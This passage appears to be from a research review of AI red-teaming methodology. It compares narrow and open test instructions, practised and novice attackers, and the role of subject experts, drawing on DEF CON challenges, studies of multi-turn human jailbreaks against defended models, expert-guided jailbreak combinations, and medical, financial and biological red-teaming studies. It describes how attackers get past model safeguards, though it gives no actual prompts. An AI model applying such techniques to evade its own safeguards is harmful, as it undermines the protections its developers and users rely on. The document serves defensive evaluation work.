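The conversations in all three red-teaming exercises differed greatly from those that users had flagged. Advice, images and software made up over 40% of the flagged conversations but less than 2% of each red team's. Some users were probably complaining about unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones, and STAR's testers could not upload files. Even so, both the open and the narrow exercises largely missed situations where real users were unhappy with a model.

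The instructions may explain only part of the difference in topics, because each exercise also had its own testers, models and rewards. The paper acknowledges this serious weakness in the comparison.

STAR's instructions also helped the organisers know in advance who should rate the results, because each instruction named the rule and any group under attack. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and members of each targeted group rated the attacks on it. When two raters disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and gave another rating.

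To test the effect of matching, the researchers also asked people outside the group to rate some conversations. Group members judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For the two rules combined, the paper reports 45% for group members, but its figure for outsiders is 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Since outsiders' rate was 41% on each rule separately, their combined rate should also be about 41%, so the true gap is probably closer to 4 percentage points than 15.

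Group members objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Whether testers belonged to the group they attacked made no significant difference to their success.

### Scripted and exploratory testing of software

None of these studies randomly assigned people to narrow or open instructions, but researchers have run a similar experiment with software testers. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes an experiment, published by Itkonen and others in 2007, in which 79 students looked for defects in a text editor during two 90-minute sessions. In one session they followed detailed test cases they had written beforehand, and in the other they explored without a script. The researchers randomised the order of the sessions.

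The students found an average of 6.37 defects with scripts and 7.04 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. But the scripts took about seven hours to write, and scripted testing produced twice as many false reports.

The 2013 paper repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit. This time students found slightly more defects with scripts than by exploring (6.06 against 5.47 on average), but again chance could explain the difference. Of the 46 different defects found, 38 were found both ways, six only with scripts and two only by exploring.

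Students who spent longer running their scripts tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45), but those who spent longer exploring did not (0.03). Explorers may have run out of ideas while students with scripts still had new things to try. The students chose how long to spend, though, so the slower ones may have needed more time to find the same number of defects. If explorers did run out of ideas, a red team with open instructions may gain little from a longer session unless someone also suggests new directions.

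In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) included the time for writing scripts in the 90-minute limit. They divided 70 testers, 24 of them professionals, equally between exploratory and scripted testing. The exploratory group found 292 defects, including 23 critical ones and 30 of the hardest to detect, while the scripted group found 62, including two of each. Much of this gap must come from the time spent writing scripts, so it does not mean that exploration finds almost five times as many defects once testing begins. A red team can save most of this time by generating instructions automatically, as DeepMind did.

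The explorers in Itkonen and Mäntylä's experiments had some guidance. In 2013 they received a short charter that listed the features to test, the goals and some questions to keep in mind. The explorers and the scripted testers therefore both had a fixed scope, and differed only in how freely they could choose their methods. The results support letting testers choose how to attack a given harm, but provide little evidence on whether testers should choose the harm. Scripts also set out exact steps and expected results, which makes them far more restrictive than even STAR's instructions.

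### Breadth, depth and mixed designs

A calculation shows what organisers give up with each approach. Suppose a model can cause 20 kinds of harm, each through one weakness that takes 20 hours to find on average, and a red team has 100 hours. If testers are equally likely to find a weakness in each hour they spend looking for it, the results are as follows.

| Design | How testers spend the 100 hours | Average number of weaknesses found | Chance of missing the weakness in a least-tested harm |
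|---|---|---|---|
| One harm | All 100 hours on it | 1.0 | 100% |
| Fixed list of ten | 10 hours on each | 3.9 | 100% |
| Open, with clustering | 20 hours on each of four familiar harms, 1.25 on each of the rest | 3.5 | 94% |
| Mixed | 8 hours on each of ten listed harms, 2 on each of the rest | 4.2 | 90% |
| Perfectly even | 5 hours on each of the 20 | 4.4 | 78% |

Testers find more weaknesses when they spread their time across harms, because the first few hours on a neglected harm reveal more than further hours on a familiar one. But organisers can divide the time evenly among all 20 harms only if they already know them all. The mixed design comes close without a complete list, although it assumes that testers use their free hours on unlisted harms rather than familiar ones.

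The table treats every weakness as equally serious and equally quick to find, which favours a broad search. Five hours would almost never be enough to build an attack that takes several long steps. If a severe harm requires such an attack, a developer has good reason to spend most of its time on a narrow search, as Anthropic did with biological and chemical weapons.

Narrow instructions also make results easier to compare. If testers try to get two models to answer the same questions, a difference in success rate can't come from a difference in topic, as it could with open instructions. But if testers keep reusing one list, a developer may fix the problems on it and leave similar ones unfixed.

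A narrow exercise provides no evidence about harms outside its scope, and readers can usually see this if the developer publishes the instructions. Gaps in an open exercise are harder to notice. Nobody tried to elicit harmful code in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, but the instructions did not exclude it, so a reader might have assumed that testers had tried and failed.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of harms with open testing, since people may discover attacks that aren't on the list. Weidinger and colleagues propose a looser version for experts, who could treat generated instructions as starting points because rigid ones may prevent them from using their expertise. Gray Swan also leaves security professionals room for judgement, asking them to prioritise severe vulnerabilities but to move on if they can't find any and to decide for themselves what is worth their time.

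A red team could begin with an open session, before any list or examples influence the testers. The organisers would then label the attacks by topic and assign people to the topics that nobody had tried. To identify those topics, they would need a list of what the system can do as well as a list of harms. Ganguli and colleagues could recognise that code attacks were missing because they knew their models had learned from code.

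Organisers should leave some open time after the assigned topics, because the assigned work may suggest new harms. Paying by the hour would let testers follow an unpromising idea without losing money. Organisers should report the assigned and open parts separately, since only the assigned part gives success rates that they can reasonably compare with the next exercise.

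## Do practised attackers find what ordinary testers miss?

Testers who can choose how to attack rely on what they already know. Attack skill, unlike subject expertise, comes from practice at making AI systems fail. Practised attackers tend to succeed more often than beginners, but it is less clear whether they find different failures or how much of their success comes from skill.

### How practised attackers work

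For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly for fun or out of curiosity. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked them to suggest others. The group included professors, machine learning engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

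These attackers learned a great deal from one another by posting successful attacks online, which others copied and adapted. One interviewee had published a collection of examples but insisted that most were other people's work. Inie and colleagues therefore describe red teaming as a team effort, even among people who never formally joined a team.

Most interviewees did not see their work as planned or deliberate. One likened it to "hacking at something with a machete", and others compared it to magic or alchemy. The interviews therefore give less support to the idea that skilled attackers work like scientists, forming hypotheses and planning tests.

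Li, Han and colleagues (2024) surveyed professional testers at the company Scale AI for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, and the testers described working more methodically. Several had worked out what triggered a particular defence and adapted their approach. One had relied heavily on a single tactic against one model, found it almost useless against another, and had to develop a new tactic. Reusing tactics that worked before saves time, but a skilled attacker also has to notice when they no longer work.

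Neither group of researchers asked beginners the same questions, so these habits may not be what makes practised attackers successful.

### Fifty minutes at DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 visitors to DEF CON attacked eight language models over two and a half days. Each session lasted 50 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges. Participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 entries that they believed had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%, although the slides give 45.39%.

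The success rates below come from ITPro Today, which covered the organisers' 2024 report on the event.

| What participants tried to get from the model | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| An invented place | 1,069 | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Administrator access at a fictitious company | 1,378 | More than half |
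| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that some groups are less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages are the share of submissions that graders accepted. They are not attack success rates, because participants submitted only the attempts they thought had worked. The 20% for human rights means graders rejected four out of five apparent successes. The models may have resisted well, or participants may have misunderstood what counted as a success. Graders accepted about 15 submissions for every 100 conversations.

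Many of the failures required little attack skill. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concludes that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. A beginner could therefore have found some of these failures by accident. One well-known hacking trick failed in all 580 attempts, so knowing only the famous tricks would have given a tester little advantage.

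Graders accepted 58 of the three winners' 72 submissions (81%), compared with 42% of the other participants' submissions. The overall winner had 21 of 24 accepted. If every submission had a 42% chance of being accepted, someone who made 24 would have at least 21 accepted only about five times in a million, so luck is a poor explanation.

Skill is a better explanation for the winners' results, but they may also have had more time or chosen easier challenges. The overall winner made 24 submissions, which would be about one every two minutes in a single 50-minute session, so they probably attended more than once. The slides identify the winners only by username and do not describe their experience.

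### Written reports at DEF CON 2024

The following year, 495 people attacked a single system, the openly available model OLMo with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. The organisers replaced the set challenges with written reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). They gave participants little direction beyond the standard of proof described earlier. Participants wrote 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

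Many participants were good at producing individual jailbreaks but were not used to proving a systematic flaw. During the first day, the organisers introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single example and a $500 reward for evidence of a systematic flaw. They received so many individual jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day.

One participant, a security engineer, began by submitting individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges wanted more. After several discussions with them, he produced systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His results therefore depended on feedback and rewards as well as his existing skill. The organisers had also made the filter more permissive than they intended, which made jailbreaks easier.

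Another participant, who had a background in policy research and testing neural networks, noticed that the documentation seemed to allow the model to give legal advice. The model readily did so, and some of its advice was wrong or invented. The organisers changed the documentation to rule this out. The participant found the problem without bypassing any safeguard, whereas the vast majority of reports concerned content filtering. Most of the hackers apparently paid little attention to what the model did when nobody was attacking it.

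Participants submitted about 2.8 entries each in 2023 and 0.4 each in 2024. Entries in 2024 were reports, which took much more work than the conversations submitted in 2023, so the drop doesn't mean that the second group was less skilled. The target, rewards and standard of proof had also changed, and neither event appears to have tested participants' skill beforehand. Comparing the two events shows how format affects what people submit, but not how much better a practised attacker is than a beginner.

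### Professionals against defended models

In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack four defences designed to make a language model refuse harmful requests. At least six testers worked on each defence, and the vast majority had tested three or more leading language models before their release. Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. Sometimes a second or third tester tried the same request without seeing the earlier work.

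The researchers compared the testers with six automated methods on 240 harmful requests. In the table's automated column, a request counts as a success if any of the six methods worked.

| Defence | Human testers | Automated methods |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%, in separate tests by other researchers |

People did far better than the automated methods, but they could hold a conversation, while the automated methods had only one turn. More than 90% of the successful human attacks took several turns. Some of the automated methods, though, could inspect the model's internal workings, which the human testers could not. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a direct comparison. The study also had no beginners, who might have beaten the automated methods too if allowed several turns. At least three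 of the four defences protected the same small model from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

A further test suggested a limit to attack skill. The testers, who lacked technical experience in biosecurity, tried to recover biological knowledge that researchers had attempted to remove from a model. Half an hour proved too short, so Li and colleagues lifted the limit and let the group spend 240 hours in total on 43 questions. The testers still outperformed the automated methods by 25.6 percentage points, but they did worse than they had against any of the four defences.

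Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need experience in the field to recover such technical knowledge. The type of defence could also explain the result, because an attacker may persuade a model to break a rule but cannot persuade it to reveal information it no longer has.

### Beginners and experts on the same task

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a fairer comparison. Its 92 participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. Half scored themselves 5 or lower and counted as novices, and the other half counted as experts. All of them tried to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used model, to write a believable fake news story. Everyone was paid $15 and could make unlimited attempts. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help design their attacks, but this access made no statistically clear difference.

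The experts tended to get more detailed answers and succeed more often, while some novices failed completely. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. None of these requests worked. The experts apparently knew this already, which saved them some failed attempts.

Experts also relied more on existing jailbreaks, and 41 of them imitated published examples. The novices' attacks were more varied. Some novices developed an approach the researchers called new, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once. Familiarity with earlier attacks may help testers succeed quickly but make them less likely to try something different.

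The experiment has several weaknesses. People are not always good judges of their own skill. Participants could also stop whenever they liked, so the experts may have done better partly because they kept going. One of the two measures added up the scores from every attempt, so it directly rewarded persistence. Because the experiment involved just one request, it can't show whether the two groups would have found different kinds of harm.

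Ordinary users can find some real failures. In a contest at Pennsylvania State University in autumn 2023, 52 students and staff looked for biased output from AI tools. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?*, retested 66 of the 75 valid entries on nine models and reproduced 53 of them, or 80%. The test was lenient, because for some entries a single biased reply from any model counted as a reproduction, even though the researchers ran each prompt 20 times per model.

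### Larger exercises in 2025 and 2026

More recent exercises suggest that skill matters most when the target is well defended. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day competition with 11 challenges. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that about 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one. The introductory challenge was so easy that it could hardly distinguish professionals from beginners.

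The players who solved the last challenge may have been more skilled or more willing to spend time on it. Another 287 people registered but did not take an active part. As a share of everyone who registered, the success rates were about 42% and 15%.

Effort was also very uneven on the testing platform Crucible, which supplied the data for *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Half of its 1,674 users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one user made 37,698, or 18% of the total. About 41% of users never solved a challenge. When users automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. But users chose whether to automate, and those who could write a suitable program may have been better attackers anyway.

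More time on a challenge did not necessarily lead to success. The median time was 22 minutes for solved challenges and 42 minutes for unsolved ones. Skilled users may have chosen a good approach sooner, but differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern, because people solve easy challenges quickly and give up on hard ones only after trying for a long time.

The clearest recent evidence on expert judgement comes from FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, which also produced the cost estimates described earlier. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 components of known jailbreaks, then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests for at least one of five types of harm.

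| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |

An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The experts concentrated on a few effective components and left out those that did little or made an attack worse. Their jailbreaks also tended to work for more types of harm.

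Yet the experts seem to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Their success rates rose and fell together across the two vulnerable models and five types of harm, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

That conclusion may not hold for experts who work more freely. Both methods used the same components, so the experts had little chance to discover anything new. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, although adapting is much of what practised attackers do. The UK AI Security Institute's experts, who developed a new attack, needed more than 7 hours to break a well-defended system. A search that cannot adapt may therefore find nothing on Claude or GPT even if a skilled person could succeed.

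Practice against strong defences may be especially valuable. In the agent-hijacking competition described earlier, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team that has practised only on weak models may therefore struggle with a strong one, even if it has a large collection of attacks.

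Sometimes an ordinary ability, such as speaking a particular language, matters more than attack skill. In a red-teaming challenge run by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, participants took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but succeeded immediately with one simple question in Khmer (IMDA, 2026). A Khmer speaker with no practice at attacking AI systems could have found that failure faster than an expert working in English.

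### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Skilled testers, like the expert teams discussed earlier, often have more time and better access. They may also earn more, and they tend to enjoy the work enough to volunteer. Sharma and colleagues report that some testers invited to Anthropic's closed bounty were full-time bug-bounty hunters, but they had also applied to take part and chose how long to continue.

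Research on software security faces a similar difficulty. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* describes how Votipka and others studied testers, who examine software before release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards. They derived a common process for discovering vulnerabilities from the two groups. If both groups follow much the same steps, differences in what they find may come from experience. But access could also matter, because people inside a company can often consult the developers, while outsiders may see only the finished product.

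Organisers need to know which searches require experts, because there are not enough experts for all of them. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, notes this shortage in software security. A fair comparison of beginners and practised attackers would keep the following the same for both groups:

- the exact version of the model, with its filters and monitoring
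- the instructions and the harms in scope
- the working time, including any time spent preparing
- the tools, the form of access and any limit on attempts
- the pay, rewards and feedback
- the standard for accepting a finding, with reviewers who do not know who made it.

Organisers should recruit both groups the same way and measure their skill beforehand on a different model, rather than use self-ratings. They should also count the people who drop out, because the beginners who remain may be unusually able or determined.

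Organisers can't randomly assign years of practice, but they can do so with some of what practice provides. For example, they could give a random half of the beginners a library of earlier attacks, or let a random half share results while the others work alone. If beginners with the library did almost as well as experts, much of the experts' advantage would come from knowing past attacks, which a developer could cheaply teach new testers.

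The comparison should also record which failures each group found, because experts might report three times as many findings without uncovering any failure that the beginners missed. Group size also matters. If an expert has a 40% chance of finding a particular failure and a beginner has a 5% chance, ten beginners working independently are, between them, about as likely to find it as one expert.

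## What does subject expertise add?

Ten beginners can replace one practised attacker only if at least one of them notices when the system fails. If the answer concerns medicine or finance, all ten may miss a dangerous mistake. Subject experts can recognise that a fluent answer is wrong or harmful. They can also think of realistic situations in which a bad answer would matter, such as a doctor asking about a patient.

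### Mistakes in medical answers

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop where 46 people spent about two hours testing four language models. Eighteen of them had a clinical background, and each of the 12 groups included a clinical expert. The groups first asked a clinician to describe their daily work, then thought of tasks for which a clinician might use a model. The exercise was less adversarial than most red teaming because participants asked questions in good faith and looked for answers that could harm a patient.

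They reported 32 prompts that produced such answers and explained what was wrong with each. The last column of the table is inferred from those explanations.

| What the model did | Why it was a failure | What a reader needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a long plan for treating a seriously ill two-year-old | It left out an urgent need for glucose, which could be fatal | Knowledge of metabolic disorders |
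| Recommended a knee replacement for a 79-year-old | Her symptoms pointed to other conditions, such as sciatica | Medical training |
| Blamed an extra dose of a Parkinson's drug for a patient's sudden slowness | An extra dose would not have this effect | Knowledge of the drug |
| Described the improvement between two X-rays of a spine | The two images were identical | No medical knowledge |
| Compared two patients for a liver transplant | It made up a medical score for one of them | Careful reading of the question |
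| Listed support groups for families in Toronto | Some of them did not exist | A web search |

A careful reader without medical training could have caught the last three failures, but might never have thought to ask about transplant priorities. The first three are more worrying because each answer was detailed and well organised, and a layperson would have had little reason to doubt it.

Many medical specialties had no representative at the workshop, so dangerous answers in those fields could easily have gone unnoticed. Because participants recorded only failures, the results give no error rate. When the organisers repeated the prompts on the same models two to four months later, 27 of the 37 failures they could retest occurred again.

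*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger event with 80 participants. Every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist or engineer. Together they wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on three versions of ChatGPT and later on a fourth. Reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) to be inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. The share of inappropriate answers ranged from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 25.8% for GPT-3.5. All four versions are now old, and participants wrote the prompts to expose weaknesses, so ordinary use would probably have produced fewer inappropriate answers.

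The organisers noticed that clinicians contributed specific medical scenarios, including ethically difficult ones, while technical participants knew how to test a model's limits. The organisers did not measure what each group added.

Many of the mistakes were subtle. In one case, the model supported its advice on pain with three references. All three articles existed and had appeared in the journals it named, but none supported the advice. A judge who checked only whether the articles were real would have accepted the answer. In another case, the model ruled out one type of heart attack because a patient's heart trace lacked the usual sign. A reviewer pointed out that the sign may appear only on a later trace.

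### How a finding gets lost

A dangerous answer can go uncounted because the tester doesn't report it or the reviewer rejects the report. Suppose a model gives 100 dangerous answers during an exercise (all numbers here are invented).

| Team | Dangerous answers that testers report | Share of reports that reviewers accept | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject experts | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| Experts as testers only | 80 | 60% | 48 |
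| Experts as testers and reviewers | 80 | 90% | 72 |

A model looks safest when the team testing it knows least about the subject, even though it is equally dangerous whoever tests it. An organiser who has kept the transcripts can ask an expert to reread them and find some of the failures the team missed, but not those in situations that nobody thought to test.

Automated judges can lose findings in the same way. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relies on them to decide which attacks succeeded. The researchers would have preferred human judges, but they note that for some of the attacks' goals, it takes specialised expertise to tell whether an answer is really harmful. Human red teams often lack such expertise too. None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science when red teaming language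 models, although a few had on other projects.

Expert judging takes a lot of time. Chang and colleagues had six medical students review 1,504 answers. At least two people read each answer, so each student averaged about 500 readings, and a third reader settled disagreements. The students could consult a medical library and were supposed to judge each answer by what a clinician would recommend. Experienced specialists might have caught more errors, but six with enough time would have been hard to find.

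### Harms that general safety lists leave out

Some answers are harmful only because of rules that apply in a particular profession. The benchmarking organisation MLCommons has a general list of AI hazards that allows a model to give financial advice if it adds a disclaimer. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a disclaimer may not be enough for a company that has to follow financial regulations. The paper's separate list of hazards for finance includes recommending trades, revealing information that is not yet public and suggesting ways to manipulate a market.

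Bloomberg, the financial data company where the researchers work, tested several question-answering systems at four red-teaming events. The testers had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all received training on the new list. Annotators judged 5,898 of the testers' 10,400 inputs and 772 of the systems' 7,340 outputs to be unsafe.

The researchers then ran four general-purpose safety filters on this data. With their default settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe outputs. Adding the finance categories to the filters' instructions helped one filter catch 35% of unsafe inputs instead of 10%. But that filter then flagged about a third of 649 ordinary business questions that subject experts had written as examples of safe use.

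A lack of financial knowledge explains only part of the filters' poor performance. More than a quarter of the unsafe inputs involved jailbreaking, and others were merely off-topic. The filters also did badly on subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm, which their developers had designed them to catch. One filter scored 0.34 out of 1 on these subjects, compared with 0.94 on its developer's own test.

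Medical exercises had also largely ignored copyright risks because they concentrated on safety and accuracy. Staff at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston used an internal chatbot built on OpenAI's models. Microsoft supplied the models and would protect the institute against copyright claims only if the institute took certain precautions, including testing.

*Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise the institute ran in November 2024, in which 42 participants in four mixed teams spent two hours trying to make the chatbot reproduce copyrighted text. They recorded 156 attempts. They succeeded in 23% of attempts on books, but obtained only dedications and short passages. They never got the chatbot to copy news articles, scientific papers or clinical notes word for word. The institute has since added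 an instruction telling the chatbot to avoid copyright infringement, which Wen and colleagues consider only a first step.

The organisers chose participants for their knowledge of AI, security, benchmarking and medical informatics. Participants could see that the chatbot had copied a sentence by comparing it with the original, which required no legal training. Expertise mattered more before the session, when someone who understood the institute's legal position had to realise that copyright was worth testing. A lawyer might also have been useful afterwards, to judge whether copying a dedication was a serious problem.

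### What each kind of expertise adds

None of these exercises compared teams with and without subject experts. The clearest evidence that testers with both attack skill and subject expertise may find more than testers with only one comes from an older experiment on telephone banking. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave three groups the same printed dialogue, in which a customer uses a telephone keypad to transfer $1,000. The customer learns only at the end that they aren't allowed to make the transfer. Participants had to find anything that would make the system difficult to use.

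The novices were 31 computer science students with no training in interface design. Another 19 participants were usability specialists, and 14 specialized in both usability and telephone systems. Nielsen and the participants identified 16 problems in total.

| Average share of problems found by one person | Novices | Usability specialists | Specialists in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
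| Eight major problems | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| Eight minor problems | 15% | 36% | 59% |
| *People needed to find about three quarters or more* | 14 | 3 | 2 |

General usability training raised the average by 19 percentage points, and knowledge of telephone systems raised it by another 19. Much of the second increase came from five problems that are specific to telephones or matter more when people listen than when they read. For example, the system gave the number of each menu option before saying what the option did, so callers had to remember the number while they listened. Among people who specialized in both fields, 71% noticed this problem, compared with 11% of the usability specialists and 3% of the novices.

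More people can partly make up for missing expertise. Nielsen's figures imply that two usability specialists working separately would find about 61% of the problems between them, roughly the same as one specialist in both fields. But it would take about 11 usability specialists to match the dual specialist's chance of noticing the menu problem.

Extra novices were less useful because they tended to find the same obvious problems. If all 16 problems had been equally easy to find, five novices would have found about 71% of them, but they actually found 51%. None of the 31 novices noticed that the system switched between the words "enter" and "press", so even a much larger group might have missed this. However, more than half of the novices found each of the three problems that Nielsen considered most serious.

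The experiment did not include anyone who knew telephone systems but had no usability training, so it can't show what subject expertise achieves by itself. Participants also reviewed a short document rather than attacking a system that could refuse to answer. Subject expertise probably helps AI red teams in a similar way, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Teams planning biological attacks

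The research organisation RAND compared teams with different mixes of skills in a study of whether AI could help people plan a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). The study tested models from the summer of 2023, so its conclusions about AI are now mainly of historical interest. By early 2026, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), leading models outperformed experts on some tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

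Fifteen teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a fictional scenario. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. RAND suggested that each of the 12 main teams include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which penalises a plan that is weak in either area more than an ordinary average would. For example, a plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3 overall instead of 5.

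The main teams with a language model averaged 3.30, and those without one averaged 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the judges considered no plan satisfactory. RAND also assigned three extra teams to one scenario, which allows a rough comparison of skills.

| Team's experience | Access | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Mixed | Internet and model A | 2.37 |
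| Mixed | Internet and model B | 3.24 |
| Operations, but little biology or AI | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| Operations, but little biology or AI | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
| AI and jailbreaking, but no biology or operations | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

The two operations teams' low scores fit the idea that subject knowledge matters, but the jailbreaking team had no background in biology and scored highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues found that its jailbreaking skills did not explain this result, and they credit its biological score mainly to careful reading of published research. Three capable people with up to 240 hours between them may be able to learn much of the subject knowledge they lack, but a red team with only two hours could not rely on this.

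The jailbreaking team may also have benefited from more lenient scoring. It finished later than the others, so only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion. That discussion had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar reduction would have put the jailbreaking team below a team that scored 5.11. Mouton and colleagues conclude that team composition appeared to matter more than access to AI. This is plausible, but the three extra teams are too few to show which skills made the difference.

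*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a later Meta study that varied participants' skill more deliberately. Teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Subject experts judged the plans and found no significant benefit from access to Llama 3. This result doesn't show whether the participants' training made a difference.

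Several studies from 2026 had only novices as participants, because they tested whether AI could help people who lack expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done on a computer. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a subject expert scored plans by novices who had used either the new Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial was small, included an extreme result and found no statistically significant difference, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

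These trials used subject expertise for judging, where it was most needed for their purpose. They do not show whether expert testers would have obtained more dangerous answers from the same models.

### Experts can be poor substitutes for users and offenders

A doctor who asks about a sick child will probably use precise terms and include the relevant test results, while a worried parent may leave out those results or describe the symptoms misleadingly. In several of the prompts that Chang and colleagues publish, the user starts by saying they are a physician, and a model might answer a parent differently. The researchers suggest studying whether clinicians with different levels of expertise ask questions in ways that affect the answers.

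Experts may be equally unlike real offenders. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants knew little about past biological attacks, and that they may not have been able to imitate an attacker accurately. Recruiting better biologists might not have solved this, because an offender may have different goals, resources and patience from a professional scientist.

Professional habits can also leave gaps. At Bloomberg's events, testers produced only 10 unsafe inputs involving discrimination and 46 involving offensive language. Gehrmann and colleagues had not told testers to target these categories, but they also noticed that testers were naturally reluctant to do so. People who have spent years learning not to write such things at work may find it hard to write them in a test.

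Experts overlook problems in their own field too. Nielsen left six of the 16 usability problems off his list and added them only after reading other people's reports. He also admits that expert reviewers find many minor problems that never appear in tests with real users, although he argues these can still slow people down.

An expert's judgement may also be open to dispute. In the study by Balazadeh and colleagues, participants rejected a recommendation for knee surgery, recorded as a failure, because less invasive treatment was more in line with current teaching. Another surgeon might have found the recommendation acceptable. As models overtake experts on some tests, more of the models' apparent mistakes will be the expert's own. A second expert who gives an independent opinion and cites evidence would help catch these.

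Most of these objections concern experts as testers, so organisers can address them by having other people do the testing and experts judge the results. For example, a parent can talk to the system and a paediatrician can judge its answers. In a test of deliberate misuse, novices can try to obtain dangerous help while scientists assess whether it would work.

### Pairing experts with skilled attackers

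If a clinician and a skilled attacker work together, the clinician can propose a realistic situation and judge whether the answer is dangerous, and the attacker can find a way past the safeguards. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies that used red teaming, some of which had mixed teams of clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists.

Nobody in these exercises tested whether pairs find more than the same people would find working separately. Nielsen's most successful participants each had both kinds of expertise, whereas the members of a pair have to explain their ideas to each other. If the attacker seems satisfied with an answer, a clinician might not mention that it looks odd. Pairs also use two people's time on one conversation.

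An experiment could randomly assign clinicians and skilled attackers to work either in pairs or alone for the same total number of hours. Other clinicians would judge all the transcripts without knowing who produced them. The results would show whether pairs find failures that neither group finds alone. They would also show what subject experts can do without attack skill, which Nielsen's experiment left open.

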